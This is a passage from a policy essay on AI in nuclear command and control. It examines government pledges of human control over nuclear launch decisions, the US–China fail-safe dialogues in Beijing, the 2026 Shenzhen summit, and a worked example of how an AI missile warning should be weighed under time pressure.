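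Governments can avoid much of this by speaking separately. India made its promise at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva where all nine have seats, and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint alongside dozens of countries without nuclear weapons. Neither act changed any country's status under the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has taken a similar approach to fail-safe reviews. Since 2023 it has held workshops with officials and experts from India, Pakistan, China, France and Britain, according to its *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Moniz and Nunn's usual phrase, "nuclear-armed states", also helps a little, because it describes a country as having nuclear weapons without suggesting that the treaty entitles it to them.

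The drawback is that each government then chooses its own wording. The seven existing promises already range from covering "all actions" that inform or execute a decision to describing a general role for human judgement, and a reader could easily mistake them for the same commitment.

### When automation strengthens a threat

Some governments might prefer not to make the promise. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automating nuclear use could help a state coerce its enemies. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation and break a long-standing norm against nuclear use. But if a machine will carry out the threat, the target can no longer count on a leader backing down.

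They tested this with members of the British Parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries such as Britain if they come to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Unlike Perimeter, which was defensive, the system in this scenario would protect a conquest.

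The experiment is good evidence about how people react to such a threat, but weaker evidence that any government will make one. Respondents read about a system in a hypothetical crisis. A real government would have to persuade its enemy that the system worked and that nobody would switch it off at the last moment. It would also have to accept the risk that a false alarm would lead the system to start a nuclear war.

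The finding still complicates Moniz's argument from shared interest, since a government might benefit from the kind of danger he expects it to want to reduce. It also makes the promise look less empty, because a state that has publicly said humans will decide on nuclear use cannot advertise an automatic launch system without openly contradicting itself. Russia, the aggressor in the scenario, has now made such a statement, though Putin could disregard it.

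### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before, senior director Isabelle Williams set out what a productive meeting might achieve. She first suggested that all three countries commit to "meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions" and agree on senior channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk. She also suggested that each country commit to regular fail-safe reviews. For the United States and China, she wanted better crisis communications and talks on giving notice of missile tests. She hoped for American–Russian and American–Chinese dialogues on strategic stability. She advised readers to keep their expectations modest.

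The three presidents issued a four-point declaration, and only the last point concerns nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, human control, fail-safe reviews, crisis channels or missile tests. The promised dialogue is close to Williams's last item, but she had asked for two separate dialogues, and the declaration gives no date, format or agenda for the joint one.

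Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote that the document would fit on an index card and mostly belonged in the bin. He noted that it named none of the wars then under way, and that its nuclear vow dated from 1985. His criticism is fair to the vow but less fair to the dialogue, because China had been refusing trilateral arms control talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Arms Control Today reported that Xi, in remarks released before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. Until the talks begin, it is unclear whether this omission matters.

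It is a little surprising that the declaration left out human control, since all three governments had already endorsed some version of it. The wording may have been one obstacle, because Williams had asked for "meaningful" human control, a phrase Russia had told the UN it did not want in international agreements. The plainer Lima wording might have been easier to accept, though Sullivan recalled Russia opposing similar language before.

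Trump and Xi also met separately that day. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House says the two leaders agreed at their September summit in Washington to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

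This understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional operations. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation, so the principle covers it. But the understanding is looser than the Lima wording, under which the human controls the decision. A human can be "involved" without being in control, and Bessent's first version refers to decisions that the machine makes.

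The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. It uses the word "agreed" elsewhere, for a plan to develop relations between the two countries, so its absence here may be deliberate. Both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons after Lima, whereas the evidence for an agreement on military AI after Shenzhen was a television interview with Bessent, a cabinet member who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

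Trump and Xi made some progress on another of Williams's hopes before Shenzhen. At their September summit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News did not report that the channel would cover nuclear weapons.

Williams wrote her list under her own name, and Moniz has made no known comment on the Shenzhen meeting. He and Nunn held in January 2022 that leaders should follow a shared principle with instructions to their governments. By that standard, the declaration at least promises a dialogue, but the understanding on military AI has no public text for officials to carry out. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

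## The Beijing fail-safe meetings and the case for official talks

When Moniz welcomed the renewed US–China military contacts in November 2023, he said that regular dialogue would help the two countries avoid incidents and miscalculation. He also wanted their diplomats to keep talking about nuclear weapons. He thought "sustained and constructive dialogue" on nuclear risk was more necessary than ever because China was rapidly enlarging its arsenal, the United States was modernising its own, and the arms control system was under strain.

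In July 2024, before the diplomats had held a second round, China's foreign ministry suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere for the talks. China had also long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal was smaller, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Although Moniz saw China's build-up as a reason to talk, Chinese officials probably preferred to wait, since a country that is still building has more to lose from discussing limits.

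Three months after the suspension, NTI and two partner organisations began unofficial talks in Beijing on fail-safe reviews, a subject that does not depend on how many weapons a country has.

### What a fail-safe review examines

In American usage, a nuclear weapon is fail-safe if it stays safe when something in it breaks. NTI uses the term more broadly, to cover every safeguard against unintended use, and this meaning is hard to translate into Chinese. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, a summary of the first meeting, lists four translations that participants discussed. One refers to preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons, and another to managing the consequences of an accident. A government that used the second of these could hold a thorough review without looking at its early-warning satellites.

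A review might cover nuclear policy, procedures, command systems, and the design of warheads and missiles. In Beijing, participants discussed personnel reliability programmes, which screen the people who handle nuclear weapons, and ways to give leaders longer to decide. They also discussed devices that would let a state destroy its own missile after a mistaken launch, although an enemy might try to imitate the destruct signal. Two other ideas were pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and sharing early-warning data. Sharing data works best when other states join in, so a purely internal review cannot deliver it.

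The United States has held two such reviews, in 1990–1992 and 2022–2024. Most of the first review's recommendations are still secret, and the government took several years and two administrations to carry them out, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. In October 2025, NTI was still planning to press Washington to act on the second review's findings.

A state can hold a review without a treaty because it benefits regardless of what its rivals do. If China repairs a fault that could cause an accidental launch, both China and the United States are safer, even if the United States repairs nothing. By contrast, a country that cuts its arsenal is worse off if its rival cheats, so it wants proof that the rival is cutting too. Participants in Beijing agreed that each state could keep its findings to itself. Publishing them could show an enemy where to attack. The participants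 suggested that retired nuclear scientists, officers and defence officials could do the work. Such people understand the systems, though some may be reluctant to find fault with what they helped to build.

### Three meetings in Beijing

The first meeting took place on 11–13 October 2024, about a month before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. The Grandview Institution hosted it with support from NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of former officials and experts from the region. Former American and Asian officials met current and former Chinese ones. They agreed that every nuclear-armed state would benefit from a review and that the subject suited both US–China talks and the P5, which China then chaired. They also agreed that other disputes should not prevent a dialogue on fail-safe, which was notable because China had recently suspended official talks in a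 dispute over Taiwan.

Moniz and Nunn led the American delegation to the second meeting, on 11–14 October 2025, a month before Moniz stepped down as NTI's chief executive. According to NTI (2025), the delegation included Admiral James Ellis, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Madelyn Creedon, a former deputy head of the agency that maintains American warheads. The group met representatives of China's foreign ministry and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, and attended a two-day workshop where participants discussed how emerging technologies affect fail-safe reviews.

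The workshop's participants agreed that a review could succeed only if a country's leaders committed themselves to carrying out its recommendations. NTI, Grandview and APLN also agreed to coordinate a plan for the following year, which had several possible parts:

- They would keep promoting a review in China.
- They would raise the talks to Track 1.5, with officials and outside experts together. As part of this, the Chinese side invited American experts to a 2026 arms control forum in Changsha, hosted by the defence ministry.
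- They would seek a joint or coordinated statement on fail-safe by China and the United States, or one by the P5, modelled on the short declaration of January 2022.
- They would hold talks with the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, led in each case by whichever side had the closer relationship with that state.

The plan to move up to Track 1.5 is slightly confusing, because serving Chinese officials had already attended the workshops. But the Americans were all former officials or private experts, so it was the US government that was missing.

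Wormuth led the third delegation, on 9–10 November 2026. According to NTI (2026), the participants worked on principles for conducting fail-safe reviews and compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks. The American team included Dean and Williams of NTI and Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. NTI described the Chinese participants as experts and former officials, and did not mention any serving officials. If that description is complete, the talks had become less official since 2025.

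### What followed, and what Trump and Xi agreed

Some of the 2025 plan went ahead. In February 2026 Moniz and his co-signatories published their appeal for a P5 statement on safeguards. Grandview was among the organisations behind the appeal. NTI also began a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on managing strategic competition between the United States and China.

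Governments have been slower to act. NTI's account of the third meeting reports no Chinese review, no Track 1.5 talks and no joint statement. Participants were still discussing how to encourage governments to hold reviews.

Unofficial talks can settle what a term means or draft a set of principles, but only governments can order a review or tell another government how their warning systems work. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Wormuth, in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, urged the two presidents to order a sustained dialogue on nuclear risk and to agree that every nuclear-armed state should hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews. The White House's account of the summit dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Both governments adopted the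 phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, but the Association thought the new phrase was as much about politics and economics as about weapons.

Trump and Xi went further on AI in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. An exchange under the dialogue was due in November. The White House announced the channel and the dialogue in nearly identical words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both texts.

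Neither government's description of the dialogue or the channel mentions nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would have to tell each other. A faulty AI warning of a missile attack might qualify, but nothing published obliges either side to report one. Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit, which suggests that nuclear command was not the main concern. Nuclear warnings may fit better in the memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces agreed to conclude as soon as possible.

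The public terms of the two presidents' AI dialogue therefore omit nuclear weapons, and they and Putin did not mention AI when they promised a nuclear dialogue in Shenzhen. Officials could discuss AI in nuclear systems in either dialogue, but they could also leave the subject to the other one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

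Official talks could help even without producing an agreement. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that a state might assume the worst and wrongly believe its rival had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch. The rival's diplomats could explain that it had not. Their counterparts might not believe them, but could compare the explanation with their own intelligence.

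### Eight minutes to decide

Isabelle Williams, who took part in the third Beijing meeting, has argued that a promise of human control does not go far enough. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 blog post, she wrote that AI could influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and weigh their options. She thought it was unclear what human control would mean if leaders depended on an AI assessment, or needed AI to keep pace with events that AI had sped up.

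Suppose satellites detect what look like six missile launches. An AI system combines the heat signatures with reports of troop movements and indicates that an attack is under way. An analyst has 90 seconds to check this result, finds nothing wrong and passes it on. By the time advisers reach the leader, a second program has ranked three ways to retaliate, and eight minutes remain before the country's own missiles might be destroyed on the ground. Ground radar cannot confirm the attack for another six minutes.

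The leader asks how reliable the warning is. An adviser replies that in tests the system caught 99% of simulated attacks and mistook only one harmless event in a thousand for an attack. The chance that the warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose one in 10,000 of the events the system examines is a real attack. In a million events, it would correctly report 99 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. If a severe crisis raised the rate of attacks to one event in 100, the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

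The software performs equally well in both cases, but they call for different judgements about whether the other side would attack at all, which test results can't provide. Petrov drew on a similar judgement in 1983 when he thought five missiles were too few for a first strike. In the example, the system has already used troop movements to reach its conclusion, so a leader who also treats them as proof that the attack is real counts the same evidence twice.

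Whether the leader orders retaliation or waits for the radar, the Lima promise is kept, because a human made the decision. This is true even if the leader simply approves the first option on the list without questioning the warning. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says Biden and Xi agreed to "keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions", which overstates what they affirmed.

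The broader American policy, which also covers informing the decision, would help a little. The analyst formally satisfies it, but has only 90 seconds and may be prone to automation bias, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers a risk for people who often work with AI.

This kind of failure has already happened with a non-nuclear system. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that the operators did not understand the complex system they were running, so in practice the machine was in control.

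### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Scharre's opponent in the debate, the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro, thought AI belonged almost everywhere in NC3 except in releasing weapons automatically, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion. Her main argument was that AI could give leaders more time to think about their response. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and nobody can change that, but software can identify a launch and calculate the missile's path faster than people can. She added that missile-warning systems already use AI, so a general ban would mean removing tools that operators rely on.

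In the example, faster processing might bring the warning to the leader three minutes earlier, leaving eleven minutes instead of eight. This would help if the leader used the extra time to wait for the radar. But some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that quick AI analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The result depends largely on the procedures around the software. The extra minutes would be lost if the plan were simply to launch sooner, but a rule that nobody may recommend a launch before radar confirms the attack would protect them.

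Scharre replied that AI was too brittle. With no data from a nuclear war to learn from, a system might work well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis. AI has improved a great deal since the debate in January 2025, so his general description of it as "completely unreliable" is now harder to defend. His point about data still holds, because improving the models does not produce data on real nuclear attacks to test them against.

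*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* takes a middle position, arguing that AI could strengthen human control in some settings and giving tests for finding the less risky uses. It favours uses where little is at stake, people have time to review the output, engineers can judge performance by clear criteria, and operators can isolate a system that fails. Software that predicts when a radio will need repair would pass. The warning system in the example would fail at least the first two tests, even though it might be the use that gains a leader the most time.

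### Making human control concrete

The Federation of American Scientists recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and military doctrine. It wants designers to separate human from machine contributions to an assessment, and to keep AI away from launch authority altogether. In the example, a label on the warning would show that a machine had produced it and the analyst had only checked it, so the leader would know what to ask in the same eight minutes.

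*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, makes the more ambitious proposal that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, much as regulators set safety standards for civil nuclear plants. This would avoid arguments about what counts as a human in the loop, because a state would have to show that its whole system, including the people in it, was safe.

Such a small probability is hard to measure. If the limit were one accidental launch in a million years, a state would need about three million years of operation without one to be 95% confident of meeting it. Engineers would instead have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts, as they do for reactors. That works well for pumps and valves but is much harder for an AI system whose mistakes nobody has seen yet, or for a frightened official who trusts it too much. Trying to calculate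 the risk might still reveal which parts of the system nobody understands.

Fail-safe reviews could combine these proposals, because a panel could ask how often a warning system raises false alarms, who can overrule it and how long they have to do so. But Williams notes that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and could be tested adequately. She also writes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The retired scientists and officers proposed in Beijing in 2024 would therefore need to work with AI engineers, and a government would have to trust those engineers with some of its most closely guarded secrets.

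A review might also conclude that the best way to gain time has little to do with AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any proposed AI system with simpler upgrades and changes in doctrine that might achieve the same result with less risk. In the example, the leader has eight minutes only because the country's missiles might not survive an attack. If enough of its weapons were on submarines at sea, and its plans did not call for launching before the first explosion, the leader could wait for the radar and delay the decision further.
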